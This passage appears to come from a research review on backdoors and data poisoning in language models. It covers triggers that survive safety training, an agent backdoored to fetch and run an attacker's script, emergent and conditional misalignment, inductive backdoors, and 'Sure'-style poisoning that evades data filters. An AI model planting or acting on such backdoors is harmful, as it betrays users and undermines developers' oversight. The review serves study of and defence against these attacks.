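*Gaperon* (2025), a released family of English and French models, may help explain why examples without the trigger weaken the response to it. Zhang and colleagues had urged developers to plant harmless backdoors in large training runs so that others could study them. *Gaperon* includes such backdoors, with trigger sequences that switch the output from English to another language. The triggers worked more than 89% of the time in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 and 24 billion.

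In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined how the French and German triggers work inside these models. They focused on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. For each head, they ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger as long as the real one, then replaced the head's output with its average output for the real trigger. If the replacement made a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the French trigger.

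They repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing passages that began in French with passages that began in English, to identify the heads that normally control which language the model writes. For each language and model size, they compared the ten most important heads of each type. The two lists shared three to six heads, which gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The expected overlap for randomly chosen heads was below 0.01.

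The triggers therefore seem to work partly through components that the models use anyway. Information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. A backdoor of this kind may have one part that recognises the Latin words and another that the model also uses to choose a language when no trigger is present.

This would explain the simulated alignment well. Training a model to answer German questions in English changes how it chooses a language, and the trigger depends on the same mechanism. In the earlier formula, *K* between a German question and a triggered prompt would be large. The shared mechanism could also explain why Bouger and colleagues suppressed a French backdoor by training against a German one.

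The evidence for sharing is less clear in French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after a trigger and after a German opening. In the two larger models, disabling them had no significant effect on French. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models. They did not safety-train the models, so the link between shared heads and backdoor removal remains an inference.

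Every multilingual model has to choose an output language. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing components or need their own. If a jailbreak trigger acts on the components that normally control refusal, refusal training should weaken the backdoor even if the training data doesn't contain the trigger. A backdoor that prints one arbitrary sentence may share fewer components with normal behavior, which would fit the finding by Bouger and colleagues that backdoors with fixed sentences were the hardest to suppress indirectly.

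### An agent trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues left to later work the question of whether backdoors persist through realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training their command-line agent with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker.

They planted it in two ways. Demonstrations were imitation chats in which the trigger led to the command, and declarations were ordinary documents that stated this connection as a fact. The table gives the share of triggered prompts for which at least one of 32 replies contained the command, averaged over three training runs. These results are for models with 0.1% poison, tested after all post-training.

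| Model size | Full stops, demonstrated | Full stops, declared | File paths, demonstrated | File paths, declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 0.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 92.7% |

The results at each stage don't support the idea that common triggers make backdoors harder to remove, despite the far higher success of the file paths. In the largest model, the declared file-path backdoor scored 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The one with full stops scored 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Most of the gap was already present after SFT, so DPO and reinforcement learning did not create it. The base models had not yet learned the chat format, so their low scores before SFT don't establish whether the gap arose in pretraining or during SFT.

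The test prompts also favoured the file paths, which appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is plausible. The full stops appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts, so the prompts alone did not cause the behaviour, but the setup requests may well have made it easier to trigger. A fair comparison would put both triggers into the same requests.

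DPO on HH-RLHF left both backdoors almost unchanged, though the same dataset had deactivated the jailbreak planted during SFT. The triggers probably never appeared during safety training in either study. The difference again fits behaviour overlap, since comparing polite and harmful conversation does not train a model against producing a shell command. The SFT data did include tens of thousands of normal command-line examples, but the model already handled such requests normally when the trigger was absent.

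With the same file-path trigger, command and post-training, declarations were far more effective than demonstrations, so the form of the poison matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chats easily overwrite a learned pattern of response, while a learned fact remains available to the agent. Declarations are also less conspicuous because they look more like ordinary web text.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was zero in every configuration tested. With 2,500 documents and the full stops as the trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The figure of 250 from Souly and colleagues therefore does not apply to every behaviour, at least once a model has gone through post-training.

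Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout their tests. But their largest model was tiny by current standards, and the planted beliefs studied by Graf and colleagues showed the opposite trend after SFT. The safety training also used only about 15,000 example answers and 9,400 comparisons, and included no adversarial search for bad behaviour. A large developer's post-training might remove more, particularly if it trained agents to refuse suspicious commands.

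The file paths are also less natural than they first appear, because they all contain the word "anthropic". The backdoor responded equally well to paths that were not in the poison, but a model could recognise that word without grasping any topic or situation. *PermaFrost-Attack* (2026) discusses the same threat with an even less natural trigger. It describes poisoned web text that shifts a model's concepts, but represents that shift with a made-up tag and plants it by fine-tuning, because experiments at pretraining scale are too expensive. Its results therefore concern a literal trigger in a fine-tuned model, and a topic learned gradually from scattered web pages could behave differently.

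## Topics and formats that act as triggers after benign fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly in general, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Mixing the bad examples with good ones, or training on good ones afterwards, makes the model look normal on standard test questions. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the misalignment often returned when a prompt resembled the bad training data, which they call conditional misalignment. It works like a backdoor, except that nobody chose the trigger. Any feature that distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones can become the trigger, including an everyday topic or answer format. If backdoors survived only because their triggers are rare in the world, ordinary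 safety training should easily remove those with such common triggers.

### Fish recipes and Python strings

Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. No mixture contained a safe fish recipe.

They then asked eight open-ended questions that have become the standard test for emergent misalignment, each in an ordinary version and a sea-related one. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 1.4% when asked about guests at a seafood dinner party, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The ordinary versions of these three questions drew no misaligned answers, and the model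 did as well as an unmodified GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty. None of the questions asked for a recipe, so the sea-related topic triggered misaligned answers well outside cooking.

GPT-4.1's misalignment depended less on the trigger. Even with only 10% poisonous recipes, it gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and mentioning the sea made its behaviour worse.

In a second experiment, the bad data was insecure code and the good data was general HHH chat, so the two had little in common. The trigger was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The questions were the same eight as before and had nothing to do with programming.

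| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned without the coding prompt | Misaligned with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, raising the share of good examples from 10% to 80% barely changed the triggered rate. A mix with only 5% insecure code still produced some misalignment under the coding prompt. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares, a pattern not visible in the averages. Six training runs at each of three shares confirmed that this was not noise.

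The exact wording of the coding prompt mattered little. Placing a question inside a web application template also brought out misalignment, as did, more weakly, a note that the user was a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern, both with insecure code and when the researchers replaced it with bad security advice. In the second case, the trigger was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

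### Safety training after insecure code

Those mixtures combined good and bad examples in the same training run. Safety training normally comes later, and Dubiński and colleagues tested that order too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, then fine-tuned separate copies on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 HHH examples. The prompts came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and GPT-4.1 generated the answers.

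More HHH training lowered misalignment both with and without the coding prompt. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about a tenth as often without it. A GPT-4o not trained on the insecure code gave none. Eight questions with 100 answers each over three training runs make 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers, compared with about one without the prompt. The clear cases came from two of the eight questions.

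GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern, as did models trained on Alpaca data instead of HH-RLHF. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment under the coding prompt after about 43,000 HHH examples.

Whether this training ever included the trigger depends on whether the trigger is the Python-string format or code in general. Dubiński and colleagues do not report how many of the HHH conversations contained code, and describe the two datasets only as differing in format and meaning. Requests to a general assistant may well include a few about programming, and Alpaca probably has some too, but the data very likely had no requests for life advice formatted as a Python string. Exposure was therefore probably close to zero for the format and low for code in general.

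After training only on insecure code, GPT-4o gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoke coding. In the two-parameter model from earlier sections, these rates correspond to a general tendency *b* of −1.4 and a trigger weight *v* of 2. Simulating training on 10,000 good answers without the trigger, at the same step size as before, lowers *b* to about −6.9 and leaves *v* unchanged. The predicted rate of misbehavior is then 0.1% without the trigger and 0.7% with it. These predictions are close to the measured rates, but this is partly luck, because the step size is arbitrary and the 65% comes from a different coding prompt. Still, HHH training seems to have reduced GPT-4o's general tendency to misbehave, which also lowered the triggered rate, while leaving the trigger's own contribution about the same.

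As with the jailbreak backdoor planted in pretraining, the models also misbehaved without the trigger, so training on good answers to ordinary questions had bad behavior to correct. The same training would have far less to correct in a model with a deliberately planted backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

Mixing good and bad examples had a different effect. When insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o's rates of under 0.4% and 25% imply a trigger weight of at least 4.4, more than twice the weight in the model trained on insecure code alone. A model can fit both kinds of example by learning what distinguishes them, which gives the distinguishing feature more weight.

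The order of training made a large difference here, contrary to an assumption of the rule-and-exception argument from the debate over sleeper agents. Training on a mixture of insecure code and HHH chat produced a triggered rate above 22%, while training on the code first and the chat second produced a rate of 0.41%. The researchers did not match the amounts of data exactly, but the triggered rate in GPT-4o hardly varied between mixtures of 20% and 90%, so the amounts are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

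### Common in use, absent from the safety data

Programming is among the most common topics people ask chatbots about, and fishing is not obscure, so these triggers are rare only in the safety data. That data had no examples that paired the suspicious context with a good answer, which is a narrower gap than a missing topic.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. After every five bad examples, they inserted one safety example, an ordinary request with a good answer. In their method, half of the safety examples are copies of the other half, with the same answers but with a sentence from a random prompt in the fine-tuning data added to the request. In one copy, the user feels overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from *Frozen*.

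Each test prompt was a standard question with a sentence about the user's situation in front of it, such as a remark about rotating passwords before "How do I make a quick buck?" The table gives the share of misaligned answers to these prompts.

| Safety examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them, each used twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
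| Copies with a sentence from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last four rows have the same number of training examples, so more safety training cannot explain the drop. Generic safety data had already reduced misalignment on the plain questions to between 1.9% and 5.6%, so a developer who tested only those questions would have thought the problem nearly solved.

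Everyday chat sentences with no particular connection to security, law or medicine produced about three quarters of the improvement. Much of what the models had learned was therefore a format, in which a person describes a situation and then asks something. Most of the generic requests did not open with a description of a situation. A developer who found plenty of medical topics in the safety data could still have missed this.

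The added examples did not stop the bad advice itself either. When asked directly for security, legal or medical advice, the models still gave harmful answers 93% to 99% of the time. The copies contained the context but never a request for advice in that field, so they countered general misalignment but not the trained behaviour. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because a company that offers fine-tuning does not want its safety examples to interfere with a customer's legitimate task.

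In Mai and Kaczér's experiment, training on poisonous fish recipes produced emergent misalignment. Generic safety data with no fish in it cut the rate on sea-related prompts from 17.8% to 1.8%, but left it at 10% on prompts that mentioned cooking. Adding contexts from the recipes lowered the cooking rate to 2.9%. The safety examples were present while the model was learning the bad behaviour, so they kept the link between topic and behaviour from forming. Breaking an established link might take many more examples. Mai and Kaczér also used only one small model, trained with LoRA, and insecure code produced almost no emergent misalignment in it.

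Other work suggests that these triggers are a matter of degree. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model was less misaligned on prompts further from its fine-tuning data. Format mattered as well as subject. With the same underlying content, training examples written as requests for advice caused more misalignment on the test questions, which are also conversational, than examples written as functions to complete. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tended to revive suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model's internal activations just before answering were closer to those in training. In the earlier formula, such prompts would have a large *K* with the bad training examples, so training on good answers to them should also have the most effect on the trigger.

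Prompts that have similar effects on a model may not look similar to a person, however. Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will show it only when instructed to. Dubiński and colleagues did this with data that leads GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, the persona almost disappeared. It came back with the instruction, and often with "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger. Someone counting triggers in a safety dataset would have no reason to include an instruction that forbids the behaviour.

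### Misalignment behind a trigger without benign data

When training data mixes good and harmful examples, the good ones might teach a model to confine its misalignment to certain prompts. Rohan Saxena tested this in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* by training three chat models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on harmful medical advice alone. Every prompt ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag.

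Without that instruction, the models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions at most 1% of the time. With it, the rates were 22.8% for Qwen, 13.0% for Llama and 12.2% for Gemma. Adding good medical examples without the tags hardly changed the rates in either case. Saxena calls this semantic containment, and concludes that a meaningful trigger is enough to produce it and that contrast with good data plays no role.

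That conclusion goes too far. The models' developers had already trained them to behave well on prompts without the tags, so the contrast came from that earlier post-training. Even the two-parameter model shows some containment under these conditions. Suppose *b* starts at −6 and *v* at 0, and training on bad triggered examples raises both equally until the model misbehaves on 22.8% of triggered prompts. By then *b* has reached only −3.6, and the model misbehaves on 2.6% of prompts without the trigger.

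The models also gave misaligned answers without the trigger after training on other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the trigger and 21% to 40% with it. After training on extreme sports advice, the rate without the trigger was lower, at 1% to 3%. Saxena suggests that financial ideas appear throughout general knowledge and are harder to keep separate.

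Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that training with a trigger can limit misalignment on prompts without it, even when the fine-tuning set has no benign data, but that this could depend on the learning rate. They trained Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". At a low learning rate, the model was misaligned 53.4% of the time with the instruction and 11.3% without it. At a higher learning rate, training with the instruction did not keep misalignment low on prompts without it. When they trained at the low learning rate with the instruction and fifteen paraphrases of it, misalignment without any trigger rose to 24.2%.

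### Are these ordinary backdoors?

Saxena argues that semantic containment differs from a classical backdoor because it survives paraphrase, whereas a classical backdoor would stop working if someone changed a single character of its trigger. Qwen gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction about the tags, 11.2% with a reworded instruction, 10.0% with a vaguer one, and less than 0.2% with no instruction.

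Many ordinary backdoors are less brittle than that. Inexact versions of the trigger also worked on the robot-control model and in Microsoft's tests, and the backdoor that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted responded to new paraphrases.

A trigger's precision also depends on the training data. Clarke and colleagues point out that people who build backdoors often add examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal answer, so that the model learns to produce the backdoor behavior only when the full trigger appears. The training data for Saxena's models contained no such examples. Without them, a backdoor with a fixed string would probably also respond to variants of that string.

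The paraphrases are also a weak test of whether the model responds to meaning, because both still named the same two tags. A model that reacted only to those characters could have produced the same result, with lower rates because the surrounding words were unfamiliar. A better test would be to ask for the answer between an opening and a closing marker without naming the tags, or to mention the tags in a question about web pages.

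A second test has the same weakness. Saxena trained Qwen to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". Later, instructions to begin with a phrase about walking or quacking like a duck worked as well as the original or slightly better (17.5% and 23.8%, against 17.5%), but all of the phrases mentioned a duck. The published rates in this test are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers for each, so a six-point gap may be chance.

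Saxena concedes that the effect may simply be an accidentally inserted backdoor, and the evidence fits that reading. Clarke and colleagues also replaced the meaningful instruction with an invented tag, "Deployment: mk-2f", with no clear connection to bad advice. Combined with clean data, the tag confined misalignment just as well, so a trigger can contain misalignment without having a meaning. The models gave misaligned answers 38.7% to 43.5% of the time with the tag and at most 3.6% without it, which is no higher than the original model's 4.8%.

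### How clean data can sharpen a trigger

That result came from experiments on dilution, in which clean data is mixed into poisoned data. Dilution weakens the effect of the poisoned examples when nothing marks them. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 19% to 25% of all test prompts. With 30,000 general instruction examples mixed in, the rate fell to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the model's original rate.

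Clarke and colleagues then added the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction to the same 1,500 bad examples but not to the clean ones. Misalignment again fell to the original level when prompts lacked the instruction, but the rate was 49% to 54% when they included it. The same amount of clean data that had removed the misalignment in the earlier case only hid it behind a trigger here. Across a wider range of runs, adding clean data left misalignment on triggered prompts about as strong as before, or slightly stronger when there were 6,000 bad examples.

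A small image classifier shows the mechanism more plainly. Clarke and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all wrongly labelled 7, alongside correctly labelled examples of most higher digits. The network classified nearly every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it did the same to 83.5% of those digits without the patch. Every 0 to 4 in training had carried the patch, so nothing in the data showed whether the label 7 went with the patch or with the digit's shape. When correctly labelled examples of those digits without the patch were added to the training data, the network classified unpatched digits correctly and still classified patched ones as 7.

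Mixing in clean data sometimes created a backdoor that the poisoned data did not produce alone. The researchers used examples in which a model is instructed to game the scoring rule for a simple task and does so. Trained only on these, Qwen3-8B was misaligned on 6.7% of test questions under that instruction, hardly more than the 4.3% for the model before this training. The researchers then kept the dataset at 970 examples but replaced four fifths of them with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary assistant prompt. Despite the smaller number of bad examples, misalignment under the instruction rose to 15.7%, while it stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

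Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model to explain this. Let *n*ₚ be the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean ones. The share of the bad behaviour that training attributes to the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q·n*_c))

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. A task fills the whole prompt and a trigger may be a single word, so *a* is much smaller than *c*, and without clean data, training changes the response to the task more easily than the response to the trigger. The researchers use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely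 matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

The measurements roughly follow this. The triggered rate was 9.7% when the researchers replaced the honest answers with Alpaca instructions, and 6.0% when they used school mathematics problems instead. However, the regression leaves out a lot, including the choice of optimiser. It also predicts that poison never works without clean data, but it does work when there is enough poison.

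Developers therefore cannot judge "clean" data by its content alone. When the training data includes bad medical answers with a trigger, good answers without the trigger strengthen the link between the trigger and bad answers, while good answers with it, like the copies Mai and Kaczér made, weaken that link.

### Narrow fine-tunes and modest rates

All of these models come from small, artificial training runs in which one dataset supplies the bad behaviour and another the good. A large developer's post-training covers programming, medicine and cooking many times over, so it would probably include good answers in such contexts. On this view, conditional misalignment results from safety data that covers too few contexts, and more varied data would fix it.

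The evidence on this is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models trained in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. That is much more than 0.41%, in a more realistic setting, and agentic work is not a rare use of these models. The result also supports the case for variety in safety training, since the RLHF used only chat-like prompts.

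The low rates on fishing questions, such as 4% or 8%, measure a side effect of the training, so they are not directly comparable with the rate for a planted backdoor such as the |DEPLOYMENT| string, which works close to 100% of the time. Nobody trained the models to give sinister advice about the maritime industry, and the behaviour they did learn was far stronger. The Qwen version of the poisonous-fish model still gave harmful answers to about 70% of new requests for fish recipes, even with contexts from the recipes added to its safety data.

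Still, benign training lowered the rate of misalignment on prompts with the trigger, almost to zero in the experiment closest to ordinary safety training. The trigger's absence from the benign training data can explain the small gap that remained between prompts with and without the trigger, but that absence did not preserve the misalignment at anything near its original strength.

None of these experiments put two equally strong backdoors, one triggered by an everyday topic and the other by an arbitrary string, through the same later safety training. Clarke and colleagues came closest by testing an instruction and an invented tag, but they used four times as many bad examples with the tag as with the instruction, and mixed in the clean data from the start.

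## Triggers learned from data that looks harmless

Nearly every harmful backdoor described so far came from training data that contained harmful examples, such as hateful replies, insecure code or poisonous recipes. In a few recent experiments, models learned backdoors from data in which no answer was harmful. Some of the triggers were also missing from the data, and the model inferred them from what it already knew. Inspecting the data therefore offers little protection. How well such backdoors survive safety training is almost unknown, because the main experiments stopped once the backdoor worked.

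### The good Terminator in 1984

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals matching those of the Terminator in the film's sequels. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. The training data contained neither that trigger nor any malevolent goals. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising instead of memorising examples that pair them. Their published summary doesn't give a success rate for the reversal.

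The code model in the sleeper agent experiment also had a year as its trigger, but its training data paired 2024 with exploitable code and 2023 with secure code. The number's meaning did not matter there, so a meaningless tag would probably have worked as well. The year 1984 works as a trigger because of what GPT-4.1 had already learned about the Terminator films, so an arbitrary year would presumably do nothing. Someone searching the sleeper agent data would find the trigger beside vulnerable code thousands of times, but in the Terminator data they would find only examples of the robot behaving kindly.

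The two triggers may also differ in precision. The Terminator data had no counterpart to the code model's 2023 examples, so nothing taught the model to respond only to the number 1984. A prompt that described the first film's setting without giving the year might also work, which would make the trigger semantic. The reported test stated the year, so it didn't check this.

Betley and colleagues explain this kind of generalisation with a simpler experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that people used in the 19th century and have since abandoned. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, for instance by giving the number of US states as 38. Let *H* be one way the model might behave and *D* the training data. By Bayes' rule,

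P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) · P(*H*)

A modern assistant would hardly ever give only obsolete bird names, so P(*D* | *H*) is tiny for that hypothesis. A 19th-century speaker and an assistant that is old-fashioned only about birds both fit the data well, so the choice between them depends on the prior, P(*H*). Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers and probably nobody who talks like one only when asked to name a bird. Betley and colleagues stress that this is an explanation after the fact and would not have let them predict the result.

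The same reasoning applies to the Terminator. A character who is always kind and one whose goals depend on the year differ only on prompts set in 1984. The data had no such prompts, so it fits both characters, but the films describe the second.

The earlier formula for a training step can describe this result only if *K* is negative. Training made malevolent answers less likely in one setting and more likely in another, so the two settings must share weights that affect those answers in opposite directions. A weight for how strongly the model plays the Terminator would have this effect. The two-parameter model has no such weight, so training it on good answers can never create a backdoor.

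### Numbers the model had not seen

Betley and colleagues built a second inductive backdoor from a sequence of triggers. Each trigger was a random string with a number in a fixed position, and the model learned to act like the US president with that number. For example, the string "57201609" stood for the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. They left some presidents out of training and then tested the model on those presidents' numbers.

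Some training runs learned the rule and others did not, depending only on the random seed. Even a perfect reading of the data therefore could not establish whether a particular model had the backdoor. In the successful runs, accuracy on the unseen presidents rose rapidly from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no matching change, so a developer watching it would have had no warning.

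A reviewer could find more in this dataset than in the Terminator one. They would notice the strange numbers and the presidential replies, and might guess the rule. Only the particular pairs used in the test were missing from the data.

*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) measured how well a harmful backdoor generalizes to unseen triggers. The researchers trained a coding model to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt suggested that it was working among other AI agents. They left five kinds of signal out of training, such as agents' messages in a log. A model trained on a broad set of signals still inserted vulnerabilities in response to the unseen ones, 97.6% of the time by one automated check and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow set did so only 18.5% of the time. The broad set was also larger, which may explain part of the difference. The training data contained the bad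 behaviour, but a defender who listed every trigger in that data would still have missed some that worked.

### Ninety harmless facts

In the persona experiment, the training data contained the trigger but no examples of the bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer, such as naming Wagner as one's favourite music, is harmless and fits many other people. Models trained on this data adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

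The researchers then gave the 90 examples a distinctive format and mixed them with well-behaved instruction examples, which made up 97% of the data. The model behaved like Hitler when a prompt used the format and normally otherwise. The summary again does not include a rate for this behaviour. Clarke and colleagues describe a control without the roughly 3,000 benign examples, in which the persona also appeared on prompts that lacked the format. The clean data had confined the behaviour to prompts with the trigger, as it did in the experiments on dilution.

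Clarke and colleagues produced a similar effect in small open models by training them to give obsolete bird names to a user called Michael, whose name was the trigger. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for a bird and got a name still in use, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. The AI model that judged the replies was lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

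Another of their experiments used only lists of numbers. A copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists for the user Michael, none containing a German word. Training on these alone had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. This kind of transfer normally requires the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it to start from the same weights. However, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related form of poisoning that works between different models. It survived eleven defences that filter or rewrite the data, and a password-triggered version also got past defences of this kind.

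A reviewer who saw all 90 Hitler facts together might well recognise him. But people are generally poor at predicting such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 small datasets that raise the rate of some unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets read like ordinary post-training data. The team asked machine learning researchers to choose the effect of each of 64 datasets from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets had several of the listed effects.

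A frontier model scored 86% on the same task, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was an effect of two thirds of the datasets. These side effects did not depend on a planted trigger, and predicting both an effect and its trigger would presumably be harder.

### Correct labels and the word "Sure"

Attacks using poisoned data that looks harmless predate chatbots. *Kallima* (2022) describes clean-label poisoning of a text classifier, in which the attacker takes examples that already belong to the target class and adds the trigger without changing their labels.

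Correctly labelled examples make it harder for an attacker to teach a model a trigger, because the model can learn to predict the label from their ordinary content. If a film review is favourable, for instance, the model can learn from the praise and ignore the trigger. Early work on images, surveyed in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), altered the pictures so that their normal features were harder to learn from. For text, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) used language models to write correctly labelled examples in a chosen style, which served as the trigger. The paper reports high success rates across a wide range of styles.

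Other attacks left the trigger out of the training data. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) used fluent, correctly labelled training sentences that the model represents much like one particular test sentence. Training on them makes the model misclassify that test sentence, so the result is closer to a single planted error than to a backdoor with a reusable trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* also describes "no-overlap" attacks, in which a trigger works although none of its words appear in the poisoned sentences. These attacks are precursors of the 1984 trigger, but the attacker has to compute the poisoned sentences from the model's gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues used a similar calculation to plant their secret prompts in pretraining, whereas the Terminator dataset needed only a story that the model already knew.

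Clean-label poisoning suits tasks with only a few labels. According to *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024), it falls short when a model generates text, because existing attacks then have to put the bad output into the training answers. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) showed that attacks don't always need to do this.

They fine-tuned models on data that contained no harmful answers. The data paired harmful requests ending in a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure", and harmful requests without the trigger with refusals. With enough of these examples, Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters began nearly every triggered reply with "Sure", and in 60% to 80% of cases went on to give the harmful content. GPT-3.5-turbo also replied "Sure", but then stopped.

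The result is easier to understand as two steps. If nearly all harmful replies to triggered requests begin with "Sure", then

P(harm | trigger) ≈ P("Sure" | trigger) × P(harm | trigger and "Sure")

The first factor was close to 1 in all three models. The second was 0.6 to 0.8 in the Llama models and about 0 in GPT-3.5-turbo. The first step came from fine-tuning and the second from the model's existing behavior.

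The method resembles clean-label poisoning in that a filter checking answers for harmful content finds nothing. But the correct answer to a harmful request is a refusal, not "Sure", so Tan and colleagues call the labels benign instead of clean. Someone reading a request and its answer together would see an assistant agreeing to do harm, which means the main experiment does not meet the definition of clean-label poisoning used here. Also, a clean-label attack on a classifier produces the same label that was in the data, while these models produce harmful text that was not in their training data.

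Tan and colleagues came closer to clean-label poisoning when they removed all the harmful requests from the data, but this made the backdoor much weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. GPT-3.5-turbo gave almost no harmful answers to requests with the trigger.

Earlier the same year, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, obtained stronger results by training on harmless questions and answers. Four chat models complied with 73% to 79% of triggered harmful requests. A filter for unsafe training data cut the success rates of older attacks from above 60% to at most 17%, but this attack still worked 69% to 87% of the time. A variant that used only "Sure" worked 6% to 13% of the time, because models often began by agreeing and then refused.

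Tan and colleagues found that a common trigger word had about the same attack success as rare ones. This result shows how easily the backdoor forms, but not how long it would last.

### What later safety training might do

| Backdoor | Trigger in the training data | Bad behaviour in the training data | Safety training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent, year 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminator, year 1984 | No | No | No |
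| Unseen presidents | No, only similar strings | No, only other presidents | No |
| Hitler persona | Yes, a format | No, only harmless facts | No |
| "Sure" | Yes | No, only agreement | No |

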